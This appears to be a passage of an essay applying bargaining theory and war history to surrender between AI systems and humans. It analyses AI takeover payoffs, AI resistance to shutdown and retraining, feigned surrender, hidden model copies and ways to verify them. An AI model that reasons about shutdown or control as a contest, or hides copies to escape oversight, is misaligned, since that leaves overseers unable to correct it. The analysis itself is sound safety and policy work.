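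Kreps and Wilson credit the economist Paul Milgrom with the observation that resistance can benefit a defender even if every opponent knows its payoffs, as long as they aren't sure that the others know. An agent might therefore still fight its early opponents to impress later ones if its goals are well known but opponents can't read how it decides. Its past conduct would also matter if its owners could rewrite its program between disputes, since opponents would want to know how the owners react to pressure.

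The risk that the same opponent will return with new demands applies more fully to artificial agents. Conceding territory or weapons strengthens the opponent whether or not it can read code. If the opponent can read the agent's policy but doesn't know its strength, accepting an offer can also reveal weakness and lead the opponent to demand more, which is known as the ratchet effect. Ruling out a second demand in the winning side's program would help more than making the losing side's program more transparent, which would solve neither problem.

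Selection bias would probably get worse if opponents could read agents' programs, because they would threaten only the agents that give in. Nearly every recorded threat would then succeed, and agents that refuse would rarely appear in the record, except when they had faced opponents that nothing deters. Someone who studied only the recorded threats would conclude that refusing leads to war and never helps, because the record would omit the threats that refusing had prevented.

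A randomised experiment could separate these effects. The experimenters would randomly decide whether the losing side concedes to a first threat. In some games, the same opponent would then choose whether to make another threat. In others, a new opponent would choose, and only some of these new opponents would have seen the first response. Comparing those who had seen it with those who hadn't would show what outsiders learn from a concession. The experimenters would pair opponents with targets at random to remove selection effects, then let opponents pick their targets in further games to measure those effects. They could also repeat the experiment with readable policies and count how often an opponent could have made a threat but didn't.

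*Reputation and Civil War* uses laboratory experiments with undergraduates to study reputation, and researchers could cheaply run thousands of games with AI agents. Neither would show how kidnappers or governments behave when lives are at stake. The nearest practical substitute for an experiment on them may be a ransomware payment ban that covers some organisations and exempts similar ones. If both groups had to report every attack, whether or not they paid, researchers could see whether criminals moved to the exempt organisations or attacked less overall.

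## What holds a winner to its promises once the loser has disarmed?

A side that surrenders may not have to give up every weapon. In the running example, suppose the terms give the losing side 30 and the winning side 70, and a renewed war would again destroy 20 of the prize. If the losing side would win that war with probability r, breaking the terms is worth 80(1 − r) to the winning side. The winning side therefore gains nothing by breaking them as long as r is at least 0.125, because it would expect no more than the 70 it already has. The losing side starts with a 0.2 chance of winning, so it can safely give up some of its strength, but not all of it.

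It can also have too much strength. Renewed war is worth 80r to the losing side, which is more than 30 once r is above 0.375. The terms therefore enforce themselves only while its chance of winning stays between 12.5% and 37.5%. Other terms have other limits:

| Losing side's share | Below this chance of winning, the winning side gains by attacking | Above this chance, the losing side gains by attacking |
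|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0% | 25% |
| 24 | 5% | 30% |
| 30 | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| 36 | 20% | 45% |

The more the losing side disarms, the less it can expect to keep. Terms of 20 are safe even if it has no chance of winning, but only if it can still force the winning side to fight, because the damage from fighting protects it. The ability to destroy part of the prize can also protect a side that can no longer fight. If it could destroy 30, say by flooding a mine, an opponent that cheated would be left with 70, the same as if it had kept the terms. If the opponent had already taken everything, the losing side would lose nothing by flooding the mine.

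The force the losing side keeps protects it better against attack than against further threats. If disarming cuts its chance of winning to 12.5%, fighting is worth only 10 to it, so it would rather give up another 20 than fight. With its original 20% chance, it would give up no more than 14. It should therefore stop disarming well before the limit.

An AI system might keep control of some of the servers in dispute, or hold the only key to part of the data. Its opponent would have to know how much it had kept, which would be hard to check if the system could copy itself.

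### Disarming in stages

Suppose the losing side has a 20% chance of winning and agrees to hand over its weapons in eight lots, each of which lowers that chance by 2.5 percentage points. After the eighth lot the winning side would take everything, so the losing side won't hand that lot over. Both sides can foresee this, which makes the seventh lot the last. But the seventh would leave the losing side with only a 2.5% chance, and the winning side would still gain by attacking, so the losing side won't hand over the seventh either. The same reasoning rules out every lot back to the fourth. Disarmament stops after the third, when the losing side's chance is 12.5% and the winning side has no reason to attack. Dividing the weapons into eighty lots wouldn't change where it stops.

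Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, makes much the same argument about civil wars. Two states can make peace and keep their armies, but a government and its rebels usually have to end up with a single army. Even if they disarm slowly and in turn, at some point one side can no longer defend itself, and its opponent can wait until then to break the agreement.

Walter adds that even a plan with a 95% chance of being safe may not be good enough. In the running example, 95% would be enough, because a promise of 30 is worth accepting if the chance that the winning side keeps it is above 53%. But that assumes the worst outcome is losing the prize. To turn down a 95% chance of 30, the losing side would have to think betrayal would leave it more than 250 worse off than getting nothing. People who expect a massacre may well think so. An AI system might care much less about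 its own survival than people do, or much more, and its opponent would need to know which.

### Paying a little at a time

Stages work better if the winning side always has something left to lose. Schwarz and Sonin (2004), in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, model a weak country that pays a strong one to leave it alone. A single large payment doesn't secure peace, because the strong country can take the money and attack anyway. A stream of small payments can, because an attack would end the payments. The strong country holds back as long as the remaining payments are worth more to it than war. The weak country pays as long as the payments cost it less than war would and it believes that cutting them would start one.

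This can work even if the payments make the strong country stronger. In one example, war would bring the strong country 1 a year if it were receiving nothing, and 1 + c/(c + 1) a year if it were receiving c. The payments rise over time towards about 1.62, the level at which war would bring in exactly as much as the payments do. At the start, the whole stream of payments is worth only as much to the strong country as an immediate war, so the weak country keeps everything saved by avoiding war.

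The result depends on both countries valuing each extra unit of income as much as the last. If further losses hurt the weak country more and more, it may prefer a war now to very large payments later. Schwarz and Sonin give an example in which war would always bring the strong country 2 more than it currently receives, so no level of payment satisfies it and no peace agreement is self-enforcing.

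A losing side could offer the winner a share of its output instead of handing over the means of producing it. For instance, a defeated AI system might keep running a set of factories and deliver 70% of what they make. This protects the system only if the winner couldn't run the factories nearly as well itself.

Small steps can make threats believable too. A side that would be hurt by carrying out its threat normally has no reason to do so, but Schwarz and Sonin find that the threat can be believable if the side can do a little harm at a time, or take steps that each carry a small risk of war. Their example is the Chevalier d'Eon, a French diplomat in London who held secret letters about Louis XV's plans to invade Britain. Publishing them all would have made d'Eon a traitor in both countries, so the king didn't take the threat seriously. D'Eon then published a pamphlet with a few extracts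 and hints, and France granted d'Eon an allowance and permission to stay in England.

A side that has surrendered could try the same thing. Suppose it is owed 30, the winning side has stopped paying, and a war would cost it 50. It won't start a war outright, but if a step with a 10% risk of war would make the winning side pay, that step is worth 0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 50 = 22. So a disarmed side may find a few small ways of causing trouble more useful than one large weapon. Such steps are dangerous, though, and the model also has equilibria in which they sometimes lead to war.

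### Outside guarantors

If the losing side can't punish a broken promise, a guarantor might. Breaking the terms gains the winning side 30, so the guarantor has to threaten it with an expected loss of more than 30. Threatening only to take back the 30 doesn't deter cheating, because the winning side keeps the gain if the guarantor doesn't act and is no worse off if it does. If the guarantor would take the whole prize, the winning side keeps its word as long as it thinks the chance of intervention is above 30%.

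Walter tested the importance of guarantors using 41 civil wars fought between 1940 and 1990:

| | Lasting settlement | Decisive victory |
|---|---|---|
| Outside guarantee | 6 | 0 |
| No guarantee | 2 | 33 |

This overstates the effect, since most of the wars without a guarantee never had peace talks. Only 17 of the 41 wars had formal negotiations, so a fairer comparison is six successes out of six with a guarantee and two out of 11 without. If guarantees made no difference, chance would produce a split that extreme only about once in 440 times. The two successes without a guarantee, Colombia and Yemen, also fit the theory. Neither side in those wars had a large army to disband, and the leaders could buy the loyalty of generals or tribes.

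I would still be wary of that perfect record.

Walter counted a massive deployment of ground troops as a guarantee if it brought peace, which partly builds success into the definition. Two of the six successes also look doubtful now. Walter counted Lebanon's 1976 settlement as a success, but historians usually date that civil war from 1975 to 1990, and Sudan's 1972 settlement gave way to a second civil war in 1983. Outside powers may also prefer to guarantee settlements that would have held anyway. Dwyer (2017) noted in *Window for Peace* that nobody had systematically studied how such guarantees come about.

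According to Walter, a believable guarantor needs its own interest in the peace, enough force to punish whichever side cheats, and a visible sign of resolve, such as troops posted where the fighting would restart. The force can be small if both sides keep some means of protecting themselves. In Sudan, the Ethiopian emperor Haile Selassie gave little more than his word, but northerners and southerners shared the army's southern command equally. In Lebanon in 1958, 14,000 American troops backed an agreement that did little more than set up a four-man cabinet.

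Zimbabwe came somewhere in between. Its settlement put many of the camps for demobilising rebels near the borders with Mozambique and Zambia, so that the fighters could escape if attacked. Robert Mugabe, one of the rebel leaders, had said in 1977 that he would rather his opponents had every seat in parliament and his side had the army than the other way round.

Ceasefire agreements between states often include milder protections. In *Scraps of Paper?*, Fortna (2003) studied how long peace lasted after international wars that ended between 1946 and 1997. Peace lasted longer under stronger agreements, even after allowing for how decisive the victory was, how deadly the war had been and how strong the two sides were. Demilitarised zones, peacekeepers, outside guarantees and joint commissions for settling disputes all affected how long peace lasted.

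Fortna finds in *Peace Time* that states usually put more effort into agreements after the wars that are hardest to end, which would make the agreements look less effective than they are. This counts against the objection that stronger agreements only seem to work because enemies who already want peace sign them. A bigger difficulty in applying the evidence on ceasefires to surrender is that both sides normally keep their armies after a ceasefire. A demilitarised zone mainly removes the advantage of surprise. If it raised a weakened side's chance of surviving an attack from 10% to 15%, terms of 30 would become safe in the running example, but it would not help a side with no army.

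Two AI systems could use a guarantor that controls something they both need, such as electricity or data centres. People control these for now, so they could act as guarantor if they had a reason to and could tell when a system had cheated. A third AI system could also do it, though it might do better by joining the winner. Something like a demilitarised zone also seems possible, with each system staying off the other's hardware and a delay on any command that would cross the boundary.

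### A captor's reputation

A winning side may also keep its word because it has other enemies to defeat. It gains 30 by cheating a disarmed opponent. But if later opponents hear about this and fight instead of surrendering, it gets 64 from each of them instead of 70. Keeping its word is therefore the better choice only if it expects more than five later surrenders, even if it cares about the future as much as the present. A government that has just won its only war doesn't have this reason to keep its word.

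Reputation should work better on the battlefield, where an army may take prisoners on thousands of separate occasions. *Until the Bitter End?* (Lehmann and Zhukov, 2017) describes Reiter and Stam's earlier argument that soldiers surrender more readily to democracies because they expect decent treatment. *Why Do Soldiers Give Up on the Battlefield?* (Grauer, 2012) explains that soldiers surrender to preserve themselves, when surrender looks more attractive than fighting on. Killing prisoners makes surrender less attractive. A Japanese soldier in the Pacific war who expected the Americans to shoot him even if he surrendered had little reason to stop fighting (Econlib, 2007).

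Lehmann and Zhukov studied 597 battles in 82 conflicts from 1939 to 2011 and found that surrender spreads from one battle to the next. When an army's recent surrenders were one standard deviation higher, surrenders in its next battle were 0.27 standard deviations higher, measured on a logarithmic scale. The increase was 0.24 standard deviations when the earlier surrenders were by other armies fighting the same enemy.

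They think soldiers take earlier surrenders as a sign that their own comrades won't fight. The second figure could also mean that soldiers had learned this enemy took prisoners alive, and the data don't clearly separate the two explanations. But a captor's political system and treaty commitments rarely change during a war, so they can't explain why the same army surrenders in one battle and holds out in another.

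Captors also treat prisoners well out of fear of retaliation. In an interview with Rutgers University, the political scientist Geoffrey Wallace said that democracies are half as likely as autocracies to commit the worst abuses of prisoners. He attributed this mainly to democratic leaders' concern about retaliation against their own captured soldiers, and only loosely to tolerance or respect for rights. In *Welcome Guests, or Inescapable Victims?*, he finds that states fighting wars of attrition or trying to conquer territory are much more likely to abuse prisoners.

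If fear of retaliation is the main reason captors treat prisoners well, captured soldiers are safe partly because their own army is still fighting and holds prisoners too. That protection disappears when the whole country surrenders. Morrow (2009) observes in *The Laws of War as an International Institution* that the rules on prisoners have worked in some cases and failed in others, and the loss of this protection may help explain why.

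AI systems may deal with one another often enough to build reputations, and thousands of copies of one system could share a single record. That record would be a good guide to the system's behavior only while the system stayed the same. If its developer retrained it, the new version might behave quite differently under the same name.

### Promises attached to threats

A threat works only if the target believes that giving in will end it. Political scientists call the promise to drop the threat if the target gives in an assurance. Strength makes a threat more believable but can make the assurance less believable.

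In the running example, the winning side has reason to leave its opponent at most 20 + 80r. This limit is 36 when the losing side has a 20% chance of winning, but only 24 when it has a 5% chance, even before anyone disarms. The opponent of a very strong state may therefore disbelieve an offer of 30 that it would gladly take if it trusted the state. This may partly explain the poor record of American threats that Cebul cites.

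Fearon suggests that Saddam Hussein had this problem before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. To convince the United States that he wasn't building nuclear weapons, he would have had to give inspectors a great deal of access. The same access might have helped the United States undermine his regime, for instance by showing his enemies at home that he had no such weapons. The United States couldn't commit to not using it that way.

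A coercer can make its assurance more believable by moving first, for example by lifting some sanctions before the target disarms. It can also ask for a concession the target could take back if the coercer cheated. An AI system could put the assurance in the same program as the threat, if the target could read the program and trust that it would run.

### The case for total defeat

The winner also has reason to distrust a settlement, because a loser that keeps some strength may use it later. One answer is to fight until the loser has no strength left, occupy the country and replace its government. If the new government wants peace for its own reasons, the winner doesn't have to rely on the old one's promises. Victors who demand unconditional surrender often do so for this reason, as the Allies did when they refused to negotiate with Hitler.

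Fighting on instead of settling can be rational. In the running example, a settlement is worth 70 to the winning side and fighting on is worth 64. If another war would reduce the settlement's value by 20, the winner should fight on when it thinks the chance of one is above 30%. West Germany and Japan became peaceful allies of the countries that had occupied them, a very good outcome for the victors.

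But total defeat can't be the only way out, because most wars between states end without it, as Leventoğlu and Slantchev's count showed. Fearon notes that perhaps a third of civil wars also end in negotiated settlements, and not always with an outside guarantor. (Walter's figure is lower, at 20%.)

Refusing to offer terms also gives the losing side a reason to keep fighting, which harms both sides. Suppose the losing side expects to end up with 8 if it surrenders without any promises. It will then fight until its chance of winning falls below 10%, whereas it would have accepted a trustworthy offer of 20 at the start.

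Total defeat may be even harder to achieve against an AI system, because the winner would have to find every copy and delete or retrain it. A system that expected deletion would also have little reason to stop fighting.

### Germany in 1918 and Japan in 1945

If the loser bargains with its remaining strength, as Kecskemeti argued in *Strategic Surrender*, then what it finally gets depends on whether the victor still needs anything from it after it gives up that strength. Germany and Japan differed greatly in this respect.

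In October 1918 Germany asked for an armistice on the basis of the Fourteen Points, President Wilson's published programme for peace. The Allies agreed in early November to make peace on that basis, with two reservations. Much of Germany's bargaining power came from the army it still had in France and Belgium. The armistice of 11 November gave that army 15 days to leave. Germany also had to hand over 5,000 artillery guns, 25,000 machine guns and all its submarines, while the Allied blockade continued.

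By the next summer Germany couldn't have resumed the war. The Allies wrote the Treaty of Versailles without negotiating face to face with the Germans, and threatened to invade if they didn't sign. Many Germans thought the treaty broke the promise the Allies had made in November, though historians disagree about how far it did. The treaty limited the German army to 100,000 men, but the victors stopped enforcing the limit, and Germany was openly rearming by 1935.

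Japan surrendered in August 1945 on terms that looked harsh. The Allies demanded the unconditional surrender of its armed forces and planned to occupy the country. They also said that disarmed soldiers could go home and that the occupation would end once Japan had a peaceful government of its own choosing. When Japan asked them to guarantee the emperor's position, the Americans replied that he would be subject to the Allied commander and that the Japanese people would eventually choose their own form of government. They promised nothing more, but Hirohito kept his throne, and the occupation ended in 1952.

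One likely reason is that the Americans still needed the emperor. Japan had several million soldiers under arms, many of them overseas, and they laid down their weapons on his orders. The occupiers also governed through Japanese officials. Germany's bargaining strength in 1918 lay mostly in guns and occupied land, which it gave up within weeks, but the Americans could use the emperor's authority only as long as he kept it.

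In the running example, suppose the prize is worth 100 if the loser helps to run it and only 65 otherwise. A winner that takes everything loses that help and gets 65, less than the 70 it gets by keeping the terms. The loser can then disarm completely and still be fairly safe, as long as nobody else can do its job.

Two cases can't prove much. The Cold War soon gave the United States another reason to treat Japan well, and Germany was in the middle of a revolution when it signed the armistice. Still, usefulness is probably the protection that carries over most easily to AI systems. A defeated system that could run a power grid might be worth more to the winner intact than dismantled, at least until the winner learned to run the grid itself.

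### Legal rights for AI systems

An AI system that lets people switch it off or retrain it is in much the same position as a disarmed army. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose making promises to such systems enforceable by giving them legal rights, including the right to own property, make contracts and sue. *From Conflict to Coexistence* describes their model, in which humanity and a single AI system with different goals each choose whether to attack the other, and extends it to cases in which the two already depend on each other. The payoffs are as follows, with humanity's first:

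| | Salib and Goldstein's model | Some dependence | Deep dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither attacks | 3,000 and 3,000 | 3,500 and 3,500 | 4,000 and 4,000 |
| Only humanity attacks | 5,000 and 0 | 3,000 and 0 | 2,000 and 0 |
| Only the AI system attacks | 0 and 5,000 | 0 and 4,000 | 0 and 3,000 |
| Both attack | 1,000 and 1,000 | 500 and 500 | 500 and 500 |

The original model is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so humanity and the system both attack and get 1,000 each instead of the 3,000 they would get if neither attacked. With some dependence, humanity would rather leave a peaceful system alone, but the system still gains by attacking, so both still attack. Peace becomes an equilibrium only when dependence is deep, and war remains one too. Humanity should then hold back if it thinks the system is more than 20% likely to do the same. The system has more to gain by attacking, so it should hold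 back only if it thinks humanity is more than 33% likely to do so.

Property and contracts could help create that dependence, because a system that can own things and rely on being paid has more reason to trade. But the dependence could fade if, for example, robots learned to maintain the data centres. The system would then need people much less, and the payoffs would move back towards the left of the table. The model also treats humanity as a single player that makes one choice, whereas a real system would deal with many companies and governments over a long time.

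The more basic objection is that people would run the courts. A legislature that granted rights to AI systems could repeal those rights once the systems had given up their means of resistance, so the promise has the same weakness as any other made to a disarmed opponent. Human property owners would have some reason to object if a government seized property or cancelled contracts at will, but it is much less certain that they would object if only AI systems were losing out.

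*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) concludes that peace is stable only if an AI system would be worse off trying to take over. In Saklakov's model, a system earns the same reward in every period until people shut it down, and it values each period's reward at 0.99 of the one before. With a 1% chance of shutdown per period, cooperating is worth about 50 periods' reward and taking over is worth 99, minus any losses from the takeover. The system therefore takes over unless those losses exceed about 49 periods' reward. Rights could change this calculation, so the paper's conclusion isn't necessarily an argument against relying on them.

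If a legal right reduced the chance of shutdown to 0.1%, cooperating would be worth 91, and a loss of just over 8 would be enough to deter a takeover. The model assumes that a takeover always succeeds, so it exaggerates the temptation. It also leaves out that such a right would make it harder for people to shut down a system that turned out to have dangerous goals.

Rights would be easier to enforce between two AI systems than between an AI system and humanity, because the courts would be a third party with no stake in what the systems were fighting over. A court could order the winning system's owner to pay damages or to cut off the system's computing power. Like any guarantor, the court would need a penalty larger than the gain from cheating, and the winning system would have to be weak enough for the court to impose that penalty.

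## How can a real surrender be told from a false one?

A winning side that means to keep its word still has to decide whether the surrender is real. It needed to be more than 80% sure in the earlier example, where a ruse would have left it with 40. More generally, suppose a real surrender would save the winning side v compared with fighting on, and falling for a ruse would cost it L. If the surrender is sincere with probability p, accepting it is worth pv − (1 − p)L. The winning side should therefore accept when

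p ≥ L/(L + v).

With v = 10 and L = 50, p has to be at least 50/60, or about 0.83.

The winning side can lower this threshold by making a ruse less harmful. Soldiers who accept a surrender usually keep their guns aimed at the enemy soldiers and make them come out into the open. If such precautions cut L from 50 to 10, an even chance that the surrender is sincere is enough to justify accepting it.

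The winning side can also check a surrender before accepting it. If half of all surrenders are false, accepting without checking has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 50 = −20, so the winning side would rather fight on. A check that catches nine in ten false surrenders and never rejects an honest one raises the payoff to 0.5 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. The check is worth making if carrying it out reduces that payoff by less than 2.5.

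### Signals that cost a deceiver more

Anyone can wave a white flag, so the flag alone proves little. Requiring a sacrifice along with it helps only if the sacrifice is greater for a deceiver than for a sincere side. In the running example, a losing side that surrenders for 30 gains 14 over fighting. If a successful false surrender would bring it 40, it would gain 24 over fighting. A fee that applied equally to sincere sides and deceivers would have to exceed 24 to deter a deceiver, but a sincere side would pay no more than 14. A fee of 20 would make matters worse, because it would deter sincere sides but not deceivers.

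Handing over weapons works better because a side that has finished fighting has little use for them. Suppose that handing over artillery lowers the payoff of surrendering from 30 to 25 for a sincere side and from 40 to 10 for a deceiver. Fighting is worth 16 to both, so only the sincere side hands over its guns. A large bond would have a similar effect if a neutral party held it and returned it after some years of peace.

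The signal can work even if some deceivers send it. If half of those who might surrender are sincere and all of them send the signal, the winning side reaches its threshold of 0.83 as long as no more than one in five deceivers also sends it.

A side that surrenders sincerely may still keep some weapons because it doubts the winner's promises, so a winner that treats every weapon kept as proof of bad faith will reject some honest surrenders.

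### How the law protects the signal

The law of war adds a penalty that only deceivers face. Its main rules on surrender are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 37 forbids killing, injuring or capturing enemies through perfidy, which means inviting them to rely on the law's protection while intending to betray that trust. Feigning surrender is one example.

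The treaty also protects people who surrender honestly. *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (Sparrow, 2015) explains that Article 40 forbids armies from adopting, or even threatening, a policy of leaving no survivors ("no quarter" in older language). Article 41 forbids attacks on anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, as long as they commit no hostile act and don't try to escape. It also covers people whom an attacker should have recognised as surrendering, so an army can't avoid the duty by failing to look for signs of surrender.

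The threat of punishment may not deter much by itself. If a ruse gains a deceiver 24 and the chance of punishment is one in ten, the penalty must be worse than a loss of 240 to deter the ruse. The crime is also narrowly defined. The Case Matrix Network, which publishes guidance on war crimes, lists feigned surrender as perfidy only where it leads to killing or wounding. Soldiers who pretend to surrender and then slip away lose their protection under Article 41, but this only means they can be attacked again, as they could before the ruse.

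A false surrender may harm the deceiver's comrades much more than the deceiver. Sparrow points out that troops who have fallen for a false surrender are unlikely to respect the next one. The change can be abrupt. With a threshold of 0.83, soldiers accept surrenders when 90% are sincere but refuse them all when 80% are. A modest rise in false surrenders could therefore lead to the deaths of many people who surrender sincerely.

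The duty to spare people who surrender conflicts with this threshold. Sparrow accepts that soldiers may attack people who signal surrender if it is reasonable to conclude that they are pretending. But a soldier who thinks a surrender is 70% likely to be real could hardly have reasonable grounds to conclude that it is fake, even though 70% is below the threshold for holding fire. The law in effect requires soldiers to take more risk than they would choose, and their side benefits later when more enemies surrender.

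### Machines that have to recognise surrender

Sparrow writes mainly about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Such a weapon might only need to detect a body-sized heat source next to the radar reflection of a gun to find an enemy soldier, but to recognise surrender it has to work out what the soldier is doing, such as whether they have dropped the gun, left cover and raised their hands. The signals also vary. A tank crew typically turns the turret backwards, opens the hatches and climbs out, while a submarine may surface and fly a white flag. Aircraft in combat have no widely accepted signal.

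Feigned surrender makes the task harder. If a weapon spared everyone who signalled surrender, troops could signal whenever it came near and resume fighting once it had gone. Sparrow also raises the problem that an autonomous weapon probably can't take prisoners. People who sincerely surrendered to it would be within their rights to rejoin the war after a reasonable time if no human unit came to collect them. Their enemies might then start to see every surrender to a machine as a trick.

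An army that fights with machines does not necessarily have more reason to risk accepting a surrender. A ruse that destroys a drone does less harm than one that kills a patrol, but a real surrender also saves less if no soldiers would have died in the attack. If L falls from 50 to 10 and v falls from 10 to 2, the threshold is still 0.83. Such an army also has less to gain from recognising surrenders at all, so whether it spares those who surrender depends more on its legal duty to do so.

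How reliable the machine must be depends on the standard it is held to. Suppose soldiers in the field wrongly fire on 10% of those who surrender, and soldiers who take every reasonable care wrongly fire on 4%. A machine that wrongly fired on 6% would do better than actual soldiers but worse than people expect soldiers to do. The roboticist Ronald Arkin defends the standard of actual performance for targeting in general, because a machine that beats it saves lives. Sparrow doesn't choose a standard, but thinks those who believe surrendered soldiers have a right not to be attacked should ask for at least reasonable care, and perhaps near perfection.

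He considers several ways around the problem and finds that each has a price:

- **Human permission for every attack:** the weapon couldn't operate where communications fail or where people are too slow.
- **Attacking only weapons, other machines or troops who are firing:** John Canning, an early participant in the American debate, proposed this. It would rule out many uses, and destroying a tank's gun can still kill the crew.
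- **Surrender beacons:** ships and tanks could carry a radio transmitter with an agreed signal, but militias probably wouldn't. If the beacon became the only valid signal, soldiers who lost theirs couldn't surrender.
- **Limiting the weapons to certain kinds of warfare:** Sparrow thinks this the most promising, since surrender is easier to recognise at sea than in a city or a jungle.

The time between launch and impact also matters. A heavy torpedo may travel for up to 40 minutes, and a ship that surrenders in that time may sink anyway. Sparrow regards this as a tragedy but not a crime, because the person who fired had a legitimate target when they fired. But if a weapon patrols a wide area for weeks, nobody has checked whether a particular target has surrendered. Using such a weapon probably breaks the rule against denying quarter if the rule requires armies to keep surrender possible, but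 it may not if the rule only forbids them from ruling surrender out on purpose.

Later writers are more optimistic about the technology. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) rates problems such as recognising basic signs of surrender, including beacons, as ranging from easy to difficult, but not impossible. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) suggests treating a person's visible condition as a kind of protective emblem, which a weapon would look for in ordinary and infrared images. *Bombs Bots and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) grants that autonomous weapons have limitations but defends them as a step towards less brutal warfare.

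Computer vision has improved greatly since 2015, so Sparrow's worry about perception is probably less serious now. His worry about intentions has eased less, because a good ruse looks exactly like a real surrender until it's over.

The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* (2026), armies typically use autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, and almost always under human supervision. Attacks on people are harder to keep lawful, because a person's status can change quickly before a strike, and whoever activates the weapon has to judge every possible strike in advance. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) adds that it is difficult to imagine a realistic battle in which armies could use these weapons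 against people without seriously endangering those trying to surrender.

Governments haven't gone that far. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and for limiting the weapons' targets to military objects, but it didn't mention surrender. The ICRC complained in August 2026 that a later draft had dropped the restriction to objects that are military by nature. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, its chair told a UN committee.

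In November, most states at a review conference in Geneva supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). The conference agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument whose legal status remains open. The 128 countries will keep talking until 2028 (Stanciuc, 2026, *You cannot hold a machine accountable*).

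ThePrint reported in March that Russia and the United States consider existing law sufficient. They have a point about surrender, because Articles 40 and 41 apply whatever weapon an army uses. But the articles don't specify how often a machine may fail to notice a white flag, and armies could reasonably disagree about what rate is acceptable.

### When an AI system surrenders

An AI system that surrenders gets little help from these rules. Article 41 protects persons, and the expert group's draft states that the law of war imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines." Sparrow presumes that there is no moral duty to spare an unmanned system unless human lives are at stake. The system's owners might be held responsible for a false surrender, but a system acting on its own faces no punishment. Its opponent therefore has to judge the surrender almost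 entirely by what the system hands over.

| What the system hands over | What this proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Its weights | The winner can run and study the system | Whether there are other copies |
| Computing power | The system has lost those machines | Whether it can use any others |
| Credentials, such as passwords and keys | The system has lost those accounts, once the winner has changed the credentials | Whether it has other ways in |
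| Control of its successors | The winner decides what new versions will do | What existing versions are doing |

Handing over a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves, is a poor signal of sincere surrender because a deceiver can keep a copy. A sincere system may even lose more than a deceiver if it hands over its only copy, which the winner can then use as it likes. Studying the weights might reveal a planned ruse, but only if the winner can interpret them.

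Handing over computing power is a better signal, because a chip can't be in two places and a system that plans to fight again needs chips much more than one that doesn't. The winner still has to know how many chips the system had. A system that declares 1,000 chips and hands over 900 appears to have given up nine tenths of its strength, but if it had 2,000, it still has 1,100.

One copy of an agent may have the authority to surrender only for itself, as a single soldier does, while the other copies fight on. The winner would want to see the others stop before relying on the surrender.

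### Proving that there are no hidden copies

Inspectors can prove that a hidden copy exists by finding it, but finding nothing only makes one less likely. Suppose the winner starts with even odds that there is a hidden copy, and each round of inspections would find it half the time. The chance that there is none rises to 0.67 after one clean round, 0.8 after two and 0.89 after three, which is above the threshold of 0.83. But this assumes that inspectors could eventually find any copy. If there is a one-in-four chance that a hidden copy would be somewhere they can't look, the chance that there is none never rises above 0.8.

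Even a sincere system couldn't honestly guarantee that it was the only copy, because a former owner or a thief might have another that it doesn't know about. If inspectors later found such a copy, they would have to decide whether the system had deceived them or hadn't known the copy existed.

Making a hidden copy less dangerous may be easier than ruling one out. A stored copy does nothing until someone runs it, and running a large model at scale takes a lot of computing power. If controlling the chips cut the winner's possible loss from 50 to 30, the threshold would fall to 0.75, so the 0.8 that inspections can reach would be enough.

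Most of the research on finding computing power concerns agreements between countries. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes several methods that inspectors could adapt to a surrender:

- They could inspect suspicious sites and use satellite or aerial images, including infrared ones, to look for undeclared data centres.
- They could check the design of declared data centres for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency checks nuclear sites.
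- Suppliers' records could reveal unknown sites, because data centres need many specialised parts besides chips.
- Cameras could help show that nobody had tampered with the chips or moved them.

These methods work best when AI development happens at a few large sites. The paper warns that developers are getting better at spreading training over many smaller clusters, which are harder to find. Whistleblower programmes and records of each chip's successive owners could still be effective. But whistleblowers have to know what is going on, and a system that ran its own affairs might have few people around it who do.

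Checking what every copy of a model does is harder still. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) expects that putting monitoring hardware on all AI chips would be much harder than keeping a model's weights at a few closely watched locations. Security at those locations would also have to work against insiders, including the developer. The paper expects agreements in the near future to rely on low-tech methods.

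If an AI system's weights have never left two guarded sites, a winner that takes control of both has good evidence that it holds every copy. No later inspection can provide the same evidence if people have been copying the weights freely for a year. For the system to be able to surrender credibly, someone therefore has to start keeping records of where the weights are stored and copied before there is a conflict. This would usually have to be the developer, because a winner that relied on the losing system's own records would be trusting the party it was trying to check.

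## Do current AI systems concede?

Most of the evidence comes from wargames in which language models play the leaders of rival states. The models hardly ever concede, but most of the games gave a losing side little or no benefit for conceding, so the results are weaker evidence about the models than they seem.

The early studies were about escalation rather than surrender. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports that in 2024 a Stanford group gave a war scenario to earlier versions of ChatGPT and Claude and to Meta's Llama-2 Chat. The models readily escalated and sometimes used nuclear weapons. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reused the wargame from one such study and substantially reduced escalation with two simple, non-technical changes. Even in these early studies, a model's behaviour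 depended a good deal on how the researchers set up the game.

### A crisis in which nobody gave way

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced what it meant to do and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Neither side saw the other's choice before making its own.

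The actions came from a ladder of 30 options, adapted from one that the strategist Herman Kahn published in 1965. The models saw the options only in words, but each had a hidden number:

| Part of the ladder | Number of options | Hidden values |
|---|---|---|
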